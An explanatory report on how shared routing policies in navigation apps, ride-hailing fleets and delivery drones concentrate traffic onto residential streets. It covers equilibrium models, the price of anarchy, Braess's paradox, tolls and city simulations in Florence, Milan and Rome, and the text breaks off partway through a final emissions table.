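# Harms from Shared Route Choice in Navigation Apps, Ride-Hailing Fleets and Delivery Drones

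## How shared route choice shifts costs onto other people

Routing software finds a path between a starting point and a destination. Drivers use it in navigation apps such as Google Maps and Waze, ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft use it to send cars to passengers, and delivery companies use it to plan drone flights. A single routed trip hardly affects anyone except the person who makes or orders it, but thousands of trips that follow the same rule can affect other people considerably, because the rule tends to give similar trips the same route. Cars then gather on a few streets, or drones over a few gardens, and the people there put up with traffic and noise from trips that other people chose.

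A *route-choice policy* is the rule by which software turns an origin, a destination and current conditions into a route. A *shared policy* is a route-choice policy that many vehicles follow, whether they belong to one company or to thousands of separate owners. The *operator* is the company that runs the routing software or the fleet. The graduate textbook *Transportation Network Analysis* (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025) defines an *externality* as a cost or benefit of one person's decision that falls on someone who had no say in it. Only the costs matter here. One is *resident cost*, which is the noise, danger and disturbance that each passing vehicle causes people who live along the route.

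### How the software picks a route

The software represents the map as a network in which junctions are points and the stretches of road between them are links. Each link has a cost, which is the quantity the search minimizes, usually travel time. The cost can also include tolls, once a value of time converts minutes and money to the same unit.

*ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that Google deployed to predict travel times. It divides roads into segments of 50 to 100 metres and joins about 20 of them into a longer stretch. For each stretch, a model uses live speeds from the last 34 minutes and typical speeds for that time of the week, averaged over 17 weeks, to predict the travel time for a car that enters now or in 10, 20, 30 or 60 minutes. To time a whole route, the software adds up the stretches in order,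 using the prediction for when the car should reach each one. According to Google's developer documentation, the prediction depends more on historical data for segments further ahead.

The next step is to search for the fastest route. Boyles and colleagues give an example with four junctions, and their numbers can be read as minutes. Going from 1 to 2 takes two minutes, from 1 to 3 four, from 2 to 3 one, from 2 to 4 five, and from 3 to 4 two. The search reaches junction 3 in three minutes by way of 2, which is faster than the direct link from 1, so it discards that link. It then reaches junction 4 in five minutes by way of 3, rather than seven by going directly from 2 to 4. The fastest route is therefore 1–2–3–4. The search doesn't have to list every possible path, because any part of a fastest path must itself be the fastest way between its two ends.

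Google Maps considers more than travel time when it chooses a route. *Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020) also lists road surface, the size and directness of a road, and government data on tolls and closures. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes how Google used 110 million recorded trips to adjust the penalty on each road segment until the route with the lowest total penalty resembled the routes people took. The fastest route matched the driver's actual route exactly in 39% of trips worldwide. Hand-set penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised that to 43%, and the learned penalties raised it to 50%. But the recorded trips reflect only the preferences of people who were travelling, so the method learns nothing from people beside the road who are kept awake by traffic.

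The software repeats its route search during the drive as new speed data arrives. According to Waze's *Routing server*, a page that mixes staff disclosures with users' guesswork, the app gives live speeds priority over historical averages and offers a new route when traffic slows.

Each of these searches assumes that everyone else's route stays the same. This is reasonable for one car, but not when 500 cars get the same answer in the same hour, because their arrival changes the travel times used to choose the route. Live speed data corrects the error only after the road has slowed. Equilibrium models estimate where the traffic finally settles.

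### Who decides, and what the objective leaves out

When many drivers follow one app, each route search serves one driver, who makes the final choice. *The power of collaboration*, by Google Research engineers Arora and Kreidieh (2026), states that all the top navigation products route vehicles individually and that system-wide optimization is "not yet present". The search doesn't count the delay that a car adds for others, even other users of the same app, or any effect on residents. On Waze's community forum, in the thread *Avoiding Neighborhood Cut Throughs*, a resident who asked for help with speeding through-traffic was told, "We do not generally disable legal routes". In another thread, *Best way to report Navs choosing unsuitable route?*, a resident was told that only a legal restriction would keep Waze off a residential street.

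Competition between apps may not spread traffic much, because rival companies with similar objectives can route drivers almost as if they shared one policy. Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues (2024), in *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities*, requested routes for the same trips from several services, including Google Maps, Bing and TomTom, and found average overlaps of 70% to 97%.

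Unlike a navigation app, a ride-hailing company also decides which car goes to which passenger. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) explains how Lyft does this. Every few seconds, the company gathers the open requests and free drivers, gives each possible pair of rider *i* and driver *j* a weight *w<sub>ij</sub>*, and picks the set of matches with the largest total weight. In the paper's example, driver A is three minutes from the first rider and ten from the second, while driver B is two minutes from the first and five from the second. Sending the nearest car to whoever asks first gives a total pickup time of 2 + 10 = 12 minutes, while the opposite match gives 3 + 5 = 8 minutes.

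A ride-hailing operator can make one rider wait a minute longer so that another waits five minutes less. An app that serves each driver separately never makes that trade. Economists call it *internalization* when whoever makes a choice has to bear, or take into account, its harm to others. A fleet operator does some of this, but only among its own customers. Lyft chooses the weights in its objective, and since 2021 they have drawn on estimates of drivers' future earnings. Uber's *Matching riders with drivers* gives the aim as a shorter average wait. Neither objective includes other traffic or the people along the street.

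With driverless cars, the operator also chooses the roads and the places where empty cars wait. Residents of Westchester, in Los Angeles, complained that Waymo robotaxis were parking on their blocks at all hours, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents* (2026). A single rule change can also move a whole fleet at once. Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) reported that Waymo's cars were off highways again in late November 2026. Without highways, cross-town rides have to use ordinary streets.

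An operator that flies drones from one depot can set every path and has no passengers whose time it must consider. It has an obvious reason to keep flights short, since a short flight uses less battery and frees the drone sooner. If that is its only aim, it does not consider nearly anyone under the path. Drones do not need streets, so in principle the operator could spread flights widely, except near the depot, where they all start and end. Two hundred deliveries a day mean 400 passes there under any routing rule, because each drone flies out and back. Further out, the routing rule determines how concentrated the flights are. Split evenly, they would put 100 passes a day on each of four fixed corridors, or ten on each of forty.

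### More trips, moved trips and concentrated trips

People who complain about traffic on their street may be describing quite different events. A hypothetical district has a main road and four side streets, A to D, and 10,000 cars cross it each day.

| | Main road | Street A | Streets B, C and D (each) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8,000 | 500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| More trips | 9,600 | 600 | 600 | 12,000 |
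| Same trips, moved off the main road | 7,000 | 750 | 750 | 10,000 |
| Same trips, concentrated on one side street | 8,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

Traffic on street A increases whether people make more trips, trips move from the main road to the side streets, or side-street traffic becomes concentrated on street A. If there are more trips, a new routing rule can only redistribute the extra cars. If trips have moved, the side streets have gained the 1,000 cars that the main road lost. If traffic has become concentrated, the main road is unchanged and three other side streets are quieter, so whether the district as a whole is worse off depends on how fast harm grows with traffic.

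One common measure of concentration is *route diversity*, the number of road segments that at least one vehicle uses. Cornacchia and colleagues simulated traffic in Milan with a constant number of trips. Vehicles used 51,967 segments when nobody followed TomTom's fastest-route service and 49,848 when everybody did. The measure ignores how many vehicles use each segment. If street A took 1,700 cars and the other three took 100 each, route diversity would not change. In *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) treat volume, concentration and diversity as separate outcomes and note that a fall in diversity does not necessarily mean a rise in concentration.

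### Delay to travellers and harm to residents

Boyles and colleagues describe a driver who takes a congested freeway to save a minute or two and slows everyone behind by perhaps a few seconds. If 100 people each lose three seconds, the driver has delayed them by a total of five minutes. That total is the *marginal external cost*, the delay that one more vehicle adds for everyone else.

When a road slows down, phones on it report lower speeds, the operator raises its travel-time estimate for that road, and later searches avoid it. This corrects the problem only partly, because the estimate includes the delay a driver would suffer there but not the delay that driver would add for others. The operator also records some delay on the wrong road. In an article quoted in Techdirt's *Why Navigation Apps, Working Properly, Can Make Traffic Flows Worse*, Jane Macfarlane, a transport researcher at Berkeley,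 describes drivers at a stop sign who wait for a gap in traffic on a larger road that apps have filled with cars. Their wait makes the small road look slow, while the larger road still looks fast and the apps keep recommending it.

Travel times don't reflect the harm that traffic does to residents. The more freely cars move along a street, the more attractive it becomes to routing software, even if they pass close to bedroom windows. Residents get relief from the software mainly when something slows the cars down, so speed humps can change an app's routes as well as a driver's behavior.

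### Why no single decision reveals the harm

Suppose a residential street normally carries 20 cars an hour. A crash blocks the main road, and within an hour an app sends 500 drivers down the street, saving each of them two minutes. Together they save 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. The scale is realistic. Hall Lane in Newtown, Connecticut, normally carries 125 to 150 vehicles a day but got 600 when apps diverted drivers around a hold-up, according to *You Can Get There From Here* in Communications of the ACM.

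If cars arrive at random at an average rate of *q* per second, a pedestrian who needs a gap of *T* seconds to cross waits an average of (*e<sup>qT</sup>* − 1 − *qT*)/*q* seconds. For an elderly resident who needs a 15-second gap, the average wait is under one second at 20 cars an hour and about 39 seconds at 520.

No single driver causes the whole delay. The first extra car adds about 0.03 seconds to a pedestrian's average wait, and the last adds about 0.15. Both figures are tiny compared with the two minutes each driver saves, so even a driver who looked into the matter carefully would still take the shortcut. The delay also grows faster as more cars come through. The first 250 cars bring the wait to about 13 seconds, and the next 250 add another 26. The effect of one driver's choice on the pedestrian therefore depends on how many others have made the same choice. The driver can't tell how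 many have, but the operator has a record of every recommendation and is much better placed to add them up.

The shortcut might still save time overall. If 60 such walkers crossed in that hour, they would lose about 38 minutes in total, far less than the drivers gained. An externality does not prove that a route is bad. The case against this shortcut has to rest on harms that waiting time does not measure, such as noise, the risk that a car hits a child, and residents staying indoors because of the traffic.

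### What "caused by the policy" means

Attributing a harm to a shared routing policy means comparing it with what would have happened under another policy. Changing only the policy, while keeping each trip's origin, destination and departure time the same, isolates the policy's effect. If *H*(*trips*, *policy*) is the harm on a street, the part due to the shared policy is *H*(today's trips, shared policy) − *H*(today's trips, other policy).

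A before-and-after count does not separate the effect of a routing policy from growth in traffic. If trips in the invented district grow from 10,000 to 12,000 while a new policy raises street A's share from 5% to 20%, traffic on street A rises from 500 cars to 2,400. Its residents will probably attribute all 1,900 extra cars to the app. Under the old policy, 600 of the 12,000 trips would have used street A, so the policy accounts for 1,800 of the extra cars and growth for 100. But with the original 10,000 trips, the policy would have added only 1,500 cars. The difference of 300 cars comes from growth and policy acting together, and arithmetic alone cannot assign it to either.

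The results also depend heavily on the policy chosen for comparison. In the simulations by Cornacchia and colleagues, vehicles that do not follow the navigation service take a fastest route that the researchers lengthened slightly to imitate human error. This tests what happens as the *adoption rate* rises, meaning the share of vehicles in an area that follow the service, but the accuracy of the results depends on how well those routes match the ones real drivers choose. Arora and Kreidieh report a *switchback experiment* on real traffic in ten US cities, in which Google alternated its usual routing algorithm with a modified one from day to day. This design can show what Google would achieve by changing its rule, but not what those cities would be like without navigation apps.

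Google switched whole cities rather than individual drivers because drivers share the road. A driver without the app still meets the traffic that the app has diverted, so comparing individual drivers blurs the effect. Cornacchia and colleagues expect their own figures to be underestimates for this reason. Switching a whole city removes most of the problem, though drivers who learn a shortcut before a switch may well use it again afterwards.

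A comparison that holds trips fixed misses any journeys people make only because the routes are quicker, though the policy caused those too. Ride-hailing is harder still to assess, because the same company sets the fares that attract trips and the dispatch rule that produces *empty driving*, the distance a car covers without a passenger. Waymo's retreat from highways may not isolate the effect of routes, because slower rides could lose customers and so change the trips too. For the parked cars in Westchester, the useful comparison is the same rides with a different rule about where empty cars wait. For drones, it is the same deliveries from the same depot along other paths. Moving the depot would test the choice of site, not the choice of route.

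## What mathematical models of routing predict

In a mathematical model, a researcher can change the route-choice policy while keeping the trips the same, which is hard to do in a real city. But these models simplify traffic. In the standard one, traffic is a steady flow, each road's travel time depends only on how many cars use that road, and drivers know the travel times and pick the quickest route.

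Suppose that 4,000 cars an hour drive from a suburb to a city and can take either a highway or a shortcut through residential streets. The trip takes 10 minutes on an empty highway and 20 minutes on an empty shortcut. On either route, every 200 cars an hour add a minute to each trip on that road, so the highway takes 10 + *x*/200 minutes when *x* cars an hour use it, and the shortcut takes 20 + *y*/200 minutes when *y* cars an hour use it.

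### User equilibrium and system optimum

If nobody knows the shortcut, all 4,000 cars take the highway and the trip lasts 10 + 4,000/200 = 30 minutes, while the empty shortcut would take 20. Now give every driver a navigation app. Drivers switch to the shortcut as long as it is faster. Each switch speeds up the highway and slows the shortcut, and the switching stops when the two times meet:

10 + (4,000 − *y*)/200 = 20 + *y*/200, so *y* = 1,000.

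Both routes then take 25 minutes. This is a *user equilibrium*, a traffic pattern in which no single driver can save time by switching routes. Every route in use between two places takes the same time, and no unused route is faster. *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic* (Cabannes, 2022) traces the idea to the economist Frank Knight, who described it in 1924, and to John Wardrop, who applied it to road networks in 1952. If every road gets strictly slower as traffic grows, only one set of road flows is an equilibrium.

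The *system optimum* is the traffic pattern with the lowest total travel time. In the example, the total for all drivers is

*T*(*y*) = (4,000 − *y*)(30 − *y*/200) + *y*(20 + *y*/200) = 120,000 − 30*y* + *y*²/100 minutes,

which is lowest at *y* = 1,500. The highway then takes 22.5 minutes and the shortcut 27.5, and the total falls from 100,000 minutes to 97,500, a saving of 2.5%. To get it, 1,500 drivers must accept a route that is five minutes slower than the alternative, and residents get 500 more cars an hour than the app would have sent them. A planner who set out only to minimize delay would make this street worse.

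The reason is that, at the user equilibrium, an extra car delays other drivers more on the highway than on the shortcut. One more car on the highway delays each of the 3,000 cars there by 1/200 of a minute, or 15 minutes in total. One more car on the shortcut delays the 1,000 cars there by five minutes in total. Moving a car from the highway to the shortcut therefore saves other drivers a total of ten minutes and at first doesn't lengthen its own driver's trip.

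When two roads are both in use and their travel times rise linearly with traffic, the system optimum always puts more cars than the equilibrium on whichever road is slower when empty. The optimum would therefore send more cars than an app does down a shortcut that saves time only when the main road is jammed, and fewer down a residential street that is the quickest way even at night.

### How much time selfish routing can waste

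The economist Arthur Pigou gave the classic example of a bad equilibrium in 1920. In a modern version, one road always takes 60 minutes, and the other takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it. The second road is never slower than the first, so everyone uses it and every trip takes 60 minutes. If half the drivers used the first road, their trips would still take 60 minutes, the other half's would take 30, and the average would fall to 45.

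The ratio of 60 to 45, or 4/3, is also the worst possible when each road's travel time is a linear function of its flow. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved this in *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?* (2002) for road networks of any shape and any pattern of trips. Researchers call the ratio of total travel time at equilibrium to that at the system optimum the *price of anarchy*. For a short proof, let *f* be the flow on a road at equilibrium, *g* its flow at the system optimum, and *t*(*f*) = *a* + *bf* its travel time.

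1. At equilibrium everyone is on a fastest route. If travel times froze at that moment, no rearrangement could lower the total, so the sum of *f·t*(*f*) over all roads is at most the sum of *g·t*(*f*).
2. Because delays are linear, *g·t*(*f*) = *g·t*(*g*) + *bg*(*f* − *g*).
3. The product *g*(*f* − *g*) is never more than *f*²/4, so the last term is at most a quarter of *f·t*(*f*).
4. Adding up over all roads, the equilibrium total *E* and the optimal total *O* satisfy *E* ≤ *O* + *E*/4, which gives *E* ≤ 4*O*/3.

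The bound applies when travel time rises linearly with traffic, but travel time on real roads usually rises more steeply. Cabannes uses a common planning formula in which travel time rises with the fourth power of flow divided by capacity. If the second road in Pigou's example takes 60 minutes multiplied by the fourth power of its share of the traffic, the ratio rises from 1.33 to about 2.15.

Actual losses seem to be much smaller than these worst cases. Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2020), in *When is selfish routing bad?*, note that studies of real networks have found ratios close to 1 in both light and heavy traffic. They also show that this does not always hold, because in a network of just three roads the ratio can stay away from 1 at every level of traffic. However, according to *A convergence analysis of the price of anarchy in atomic congestion games* (2020), researchers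 have proved that the ratio tends to 1 as total demand grows for a large class of delay functions, including all polynomials.

The highway example follows this pattern. With fewer than 1,000 cars an hour, the equilibrium and the optimum both put every car on the highway. At 2,000 cars, the equilibrium has a total travel time 6.7% above the optimum and puts no cars on the shortcut. At 4,000 cars, the excess is 2.6% and 1,000 cars take the shortcut. At 8,000 cars, the excess is 0.9% and 3,000 cars take it. Selfish routing becomes nearly efficient for drivers as traffic on the shortcut grows, so a low price of anarchy is not evidence that residents are unharmed. The additional cars come from more trips, with the routing rule unchanged.

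### Braess's paradox

Opening a new road can slow everyone down even if nobody makes an extra trip. The mathematician Dietrich Braess showed this in 1968 with an example of six cars. *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (Bittihn and Schadschneider, 2020) gives his numbers, which can be read as minutes. Two routes lead from start to finish, each with a narrow road that takes 10*n* minutes when *n* cars use it and a wide road that takes 50 + *n* minutes. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. Before the new road opens, three cars take each route, and every trip takes 30 + 53 = 83 minutes.

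Then a connecting road opens that lets drivers use both narrow roads and skip both wide ones. The new road takes 10 + *n* minutes. The first driver to try it needs 30 + 11 + 40 = 81 minutes and saves two. But that driver is the fourth car on the second narrow road, so the three others there each lose ten minutes. More drivers follow, until two cars take each of the three routes and everyone needs 92 minutes. No driver gains by returning alone to an old route, because the trip would then take 93.

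Braess's equations leave out random variation and the way cars block each other. Bittihn and Schadschneider included both by simulating individual cars on the same network. The simulated drivers chose routes using either their own past trips or information like that from an app, and both kinds of information led them into the slow equilibrium. But in the researchers' earlier simulations of this network, the new road helped when traffic was light, and they found no equilibrium in very dense traffic.

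### Counting the residents and setting the toll

So far the totals include only drivers. Suppose each car on the shortcut also imposes a resident cost worth as much as *k* minutes of a driver's time. The quantity to minimize becomes *T*(*y*) + *ky*. Its slope is −30 + *y*/50 + *k*, which is zero at

*y* = 1,500 − 50*k*.

If *k* is 10, the best number of cars on the shortcut is 1,000. If *k* is 30 or more, it is none.

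| Traffic pattern | Cars on shortcut | Drivers' total (minutes) | Total with residents, *k* = 10 | Total with residents, *k* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the shortcut | 0 | 120,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| User equilibrium | 1,000 | 100,000 | 110,000 | 130,000 |
| System optimum | 1,500 | 97,500 | 112,500 | 142,500 |

With *k* = 10, the app's selfish routing is the best possible because the two effects it ignores cancel out. If one more car left the highway, other drivers would gain ten minutes and residents would lose ten. Above *k* = 20, the harm to residents outweighs what drivers gained from discovering the shortcut. Whether the app does more good than harm therefore depends on *k*, which cannot be determined from a traffic model.

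A *marginal-cost toll* charges each driver for the harm the trip does to others. On the highway that harm is *x*/200 minutes, since each of *x* cars loses 1/200 of a minute. On the shortcut it is *y*/200 + *k*. Drivers who each minimize time plus toll then produce the best split on their own.

| *k* | Best number on shortcut | Highway toll (minutes) | Shortcut toll (minutes) | Dearer road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
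| 0 | 1,500 | 12.5 | 7.5 | Highway, by 5 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 15 | 15 | Neither |
| 20 | 500 | 17.5 | 22.5 | Shortcut, by 5 |
| 30 | 0 | 20 | 30 | Shortcut, by 10 |

When the number of trips is fixed, only the difference between the tolls affects route choice. The shortcut toll minus the highway toll equals *k*/2 − 5 minutes. If drivers value a minute at 30 cents, the shortcut toll in the last row is $3 higher than the highway toll. The first row shows the risk of a toll that counts only delay, which is higher on the highway and pushes 500 more cars an hour into the residential streets.

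The formula for these tolls assumes that all drivers value time equally and know the tolls before they choose a route, and that every car does the same harm. If people can also stay at home, the level of each toll matters as well as the difference between them. If each additional car does more harm than the last, as with the pedestrian's waiting time, the optimum still has a simple form, with the toll set by the harm of one more car at the best traffic level. If the first few cars do most of the damage, the best plan may be to keep cars off one street and accept heavy traffic on another.

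### When one operator controls most of the cars

Now let one company operate 3,000 of the 4,000 cars, as a large robotaxi fleet might, while 1,000 drivers still choose for themselves. The company wants the lowest total travel time for its own cars. If it sends *y* of them by the shortcut and the independent drivers stay on the highway, its total is

(3,000 − *y*)(30 − *y*/200) + *y*(20 + *y*/200) = 90,000 − 25*y* + *y*²/100 minutes,

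which is lowest at *y* = 1,250. The highway then takes 23.75 minutes and the shortcut 26.25. The independent drivers have no reason to leave the highway, so all 1,250 cars on the shortcut belong to the company.

A company can reduce its fleet's total travel time by sending some cars by a route that is 2.5 minutes slower. At the equilibrium split, 1,000 of its cars take the shortcut and 2,000 take the highway. Moving one more car to the shortcut barely changes that car's travel time, because both routes take 25 minutes. The company's highway cars save ten minutes between them and its shortcut cars lose five, so the fleet's total falls by five minutes. The 1,000 independent drivers also save five minutes between them, but the company doesn't count that saving, so it stops at 1,250 cars on the shortcut instead of going on to 1,500.

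However large a fleet grows, it accounts for delays to its own cars but not for the resident cost, because disturbing residents doesn't slow its cars. In the example, the street gets busier because the fleet accounts for part of the delay it causes. Compared with the user equilibrium, all drivers together save 1,875 minutes, but if *k* is 10, the 250 extra cars add 2,500 to the resident cost.

A smaller fleet might change nothing. If a company with 1,000 cars sent 500 on each route, the independent drivers would adjust until the shortcut again carried 1,000 cars. They could offset the fleet's choices in this way until it exceeded 2,000 cars, half of all traffic, because by then no independent drivers would be left on the shortcut to switch. This depends on the independent drivers knowing both routes and responding quickly.

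When many such large players share the traffic on a general network, the outcome approaches the ordinary user equilibrium as their number grows, a result that *Coalitions in nonatomic network congestion games* (2012) credits to Haurie and Marcotte. In *The Impact of Oligopolistic Competition in Networks*, Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses (2009) proved that on some networks, competition between large players gives a higher total travel time than the user equilibrium does, even though each player avoids delaying its own vehicles. They also proved that this cannot happen when the competitors are completely symmetric. Real fleets serve different districts and differ in size, so that guarantee probably doesn't cover them.

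Collusion means that several players start to route as one. *The effect of collusion in congestion games* introduced the usual model, and *Collusion in Atomic Splittable Routing Games* applies it to players that are already large, such as companies that merge. In the highway example, two rival fleets of 1,500 cars each would put a total of about 1,167 cars on the shortcut. If they merged, they would put 1,250 there. The merger would save drivers about 490 minutes in total and send 83 more cars past people's homes. Cominetti and colleagues give examples of other networks in which players who merge end up worse off, even though they control more of the traffic, because the remaining players respond to the change.

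All of these theorems concern only travel time, so even a proof that a merger reduces total travel time would not show how it affects residents. They also assume that each company already knows the best response to its rivals, but a fleet that learns its routes by trial and error may end up with different routes from those the theorems predict.

### Apps as a game between two kinds of driver

In practice, only some drivers follow an app. Suppose the rest stay on the highway. At 10% adoption, all 400 app users take the shortcut and need 22 minutes, while everyone else needs 28. At 25%, the 1,000 app users bring both routes to 25 minutes. Further adoption doesn't change travel times, because new users spread over two equally fast routes.

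Keimer, Laurent-Brouty and colleagues (2017), in *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management*, found the same pattern in a model of the I-210 freeway near Los Angeles and two parallel main streets. With 27,500 vehicles an hour, travel times became equal at around 17% app use. Cabannes reports a similar model with 20,000 vehicles an hour, a highway that can carry 6,000 and two side roads that can carry 2,000 each. It reaches equilibrium at 18% app use.

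In models like these, where drivers without the app stay on the highway, the threshold is the share of traffic on the side roads at equilibrium. It therefore depends on how much room those roads have, and neither 17% nor 18% is a general tipping point. The inputs are also extreme. In Cabannes's version, 16,400 vehicles an hour remain on a highway built for 6,000 even at equilibrium. A real highway could not carry that flow, but the planning formula allows it and returns a travel time about nine times that of an empty road. The result is sound only qualitatively, in showing that a small minority of app users can be enough to fill the side roads.

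Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen (2016), in *Negative externalities of GPS-enabled routing applications*, modeled traffic across all of Los Angeles as a game between two classes of drivers. App users minimize travel time. The other drivers know little about small roads and prefer big ones, which they consider safe and fast, so the model adds a penalty to small roads only for them (Thai, Laurent and Bayen, 2017, *Negative Externalities of GPS-Enabled Applications*). At equilibrium, no driver can do better by their own group's measure by changing routes. According to a passage from the paper in Boing Boing's *GPS routing increases city throughput by shifting traffic jams onto residential streets* (2018), total distance driven fell as app use rose, but the share of trips that included 10 to 20 minutes on low-capacity roads rose sharply for both groups. The relative increase on those roads was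 large partly because they had carried so little traffic before. The model kept trips fixed, so the shift came from the routing rule.

Cabannes proved that, in this kind of game, the average time a driver could save by switching to the best route, given what everyone else does, never rises as app adoption grows. This holds on any network, provided that travel times rise with traffic and app users have perfect information. In the highway example, the average saving starts at ten minutes and reaches zero at 25% adoption. A model of Los Angeles with 96,077 pairs of origins and destinations was consistent with the theorem. It also showed how a shared policy concentrates traffic as adoption grows. On one busy trip, from near Compton to just north of Burbank, almost all app users took the same route until adoption reached 35%. By then, traffic from other trips had filled that route, and app users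 switched to others.

Moving traffic closer to equilibrium does not always make trips faster. Cabannes shows this with two versions of a 100-car Braess network that differ only in what drivers without the app know. In the first, they know only the route over the connecting road. In the second, they know every road except that one. Without the app, trips take 4.25 time units in the first version and 3.5 in the second. Full app adoption leads to the same equilibrium in both, where every trip takes 3.75 units according to the network's equations. The app therefore shortens everyone's trip in the first version and lengthens it in the second.

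*Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) models two routes with linear delays to work out when further app adoption makes average travel time worse. Drivers without the app split between the routes in fixed proportions. If the route the app first recommends is also the faster one when empty, average travel time can fall at first as adoption grows, but it starts to rise again before the two routes' travel times become equal.

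To apply their formulas to the highway example, suppose half of the drivers used the shortcut out of habit before apps existed, so the street carried 2,000 cars. The app now sends people back to the highway. At 25% adoption, the shortcut carries 1,500 cars, which is the system optimum. At 50%, it carries 1,000, and the time saving disappears again, although residents have half the traffic they started with.

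Toso and colleagues also give each route a limited capacity, which the standard model lacks. Suppose the shortcut admits at most 800 cars an hour and everyone without the app takes the highway. By their formulas, the shortcut is full at 20% adoption. At 30% and above, the app directs 1,200 cars an hour there, and the queue at the entrance grows by 400 cars an hour even though the highway has room. The queue forms because the model's app compares travel times on the two routes and ignores the wait to enter them. An app that measured the queue would probably send fewer drivers to the shortcut.

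Route information can also separate app users from other drivers. *Traffic flow splitting from crowdsourced digital route choice support* (Storch, Schröder and Timme, 2021) models commuters who choose a route each morning based on their beliefs about travel times. Drivers without an app update their belief only about the route they have just driven, while app users also receive reports pooled from other users. Over time the two groups can settle on different routes, which may leave road space unused and lengthen trips overall. The model does not assume perfect information, and the equilibrium guaranteed by Cabannes's theorem need not appear.

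### When everyone reacts to the same information

An equilibrium model calculates where traffic would settle and assumes that it gets there, but delayed information can keep it from settling. Suppose half of the 4,000 drivers use an app that sends them all to whichever route was faster in the last interval, while the other half stay on the highway. When everyone is on the highway, it takes 30 minutes and the shortcut takes 20, so the app sends all 2,000 of its users to the shortcut. The highway then takes 20 minutes and the shortcut 30, so the app sends them all back. The shortcut alternates between no cars and 2,000, and the average trip takes 27.5 minutes instead of the 25 it would take at equilibrium. If the app had moved only half of its users the first time, both routes would have taken 25 minutes and the swings would have ended.

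Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, show that swings can occur even when the information has no delay. They model two identical parallel highways and let drivers change their minds gradually: the share choosing a road grows faster the shorter its travel time is compared with the other's. When both roads have queues, each lets cars out at its maximum rate. If *r* is the share of arriving cars that choose the first road, *z* is how much longer the queue on the second road is, and *λ* is the rate of arrivals, then

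*dz/dt* = *λ*(1 − 2*r*) and *dr/dt* = *r*(1 − *r*)*z*.

While the first road has the shorter queue, its share keeps growing. That share peaks when the queues are equal, so the first queue then becomes the longer one and the process reverses. The quantity *z*²/2 − *λ*[ln *r* + ln(1 − *r*)] stays constant, so the system circles the equilibrium and never settles. (The paper prints the second logarithm with the opposite sign, but the sign shown here follows from the equations.) When neither road has a queue, the swings die out.

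The cycle can continue forever only if both roads stay congested. The combined queue shrinks whenever fewer cars arrive than the two roads can discharge, so unless arrivals exactly match capacity, the model predicts swings during a rush hour but not endless ones. Toso and colleagues proved that traffic in their two-route model always converges to a single equilibrium. The two results are compatible because the models make different assumptions. In Toso and colleagues' model, the app users' split depends directly on current travel times, and neither route admits more cars than it can carry. In Bianchin and Pasqualetti's, travel times affect only how fast the split changes, so it keeps moving in the old direction for a while after conditions have reversed.

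A forecast can reduce overshooting if it includes the effect of the operator's own advice. In Cabannes's simulation of the I-210, the app used only current and past speeds, and its predictions got worse once more than about 30% of drivers making the trip followed it. Bianchin and Pasqualetti suggest regulating how quickly drivers react, which an operator could do by changing how often the app updates its advice. With less frequent updates, some drivers would stay longer on a route that has stopped being the fastest.

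## What traffic simulations find as adoption grows

The models in the previous section treat traffic as a steady flow on a few roads. A traffic simulation moves individual vehicles across a map of a real city, where they queue at junctions and hold each other up. Researchers can rerun the same trips with more drivers following an app each time, which is impossible on real streets.

### Florence, Milan and Rome

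The study that counted road segments in Milan also covered Florence and Rome. *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) describes the method in full. The researchers used a year of GPS records from private cars, covering 2% to 5% of registered vehicles, to find out where people drive. They divided each city into one-kilometre squares, counted the trips between squares in the Wednesday morning peak, and generated simulated trips in the same proportions. They then requested routes for these trips from six services: Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox, and TomTom's fastest, shortest and eco-friendly options.

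The simulations tested each service at adoption rates from 0 to 100%, in steps of 10 percentage points. Each step had ten runs, each with a different random selection of drivers following the service. The simulations used SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, and drivers without the service took an imperfect version of SUMO's own fastest route.

The trip patterns come from GPS data for only 1,184 cars in Florence and 1,965 in Rome, compared with 15,997 in Milan. Each simulated trip starts and ends on a random road segment within its square, so the results are probably more reliable for main corridors than for individual side streets.

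In heavy traffic, full adoption reduced route diversity by 11.8% to 14.3% in Florence, 3.8% to 6.9% in Milan and 9.7% to 14.3% in Rome, depending on the service. Route diversity rose by about 1% at most until adoption reached roughly 25% to 50%, then fell. Results were similar when drivers used a mixture of services.

Part of this fall comes from how the simulations were set up. Drivers without the service each make their own random errors, so two neighbors with the same trip often take different roads, while the service gives them the same one. Almost any consistent rule would look less diverse than random errors. Cornacchia and colleagues also measured how unevenly CO₂ emissions fell across the network, which takes traffic volume into account. Between 50% and 100% adoption, the share of emissions on the most polluted fifth of road segments rose by 2.0 percentage points in Florence, 2.3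 in Milan and 3.9 in Rome. In Florence and Milan, emissions were more even at 50% adoption than at either 0 or 100%, so moderate use of an app spread traffic out.

### Where more adoption stops helping

In light traffic, full adoption cut emissions by 2% to 5% in Florence and 7% to 11% in Milan. In Rome, three services cut them by up to 3.7% and three others raised them by up to 2.4%. The table compares emissions in heavy traffic with those at zero adoption. Each cell gives the largest reduction in CO₂, the adoption rate at which it occurred, and the reduction at full adoption. A minus sign means emissions rose.

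| Service | Florence | Milan | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | 27.3% at 70%; 26.0% | 19.9% at 100% | 2.2% at 40%; −2.2% |
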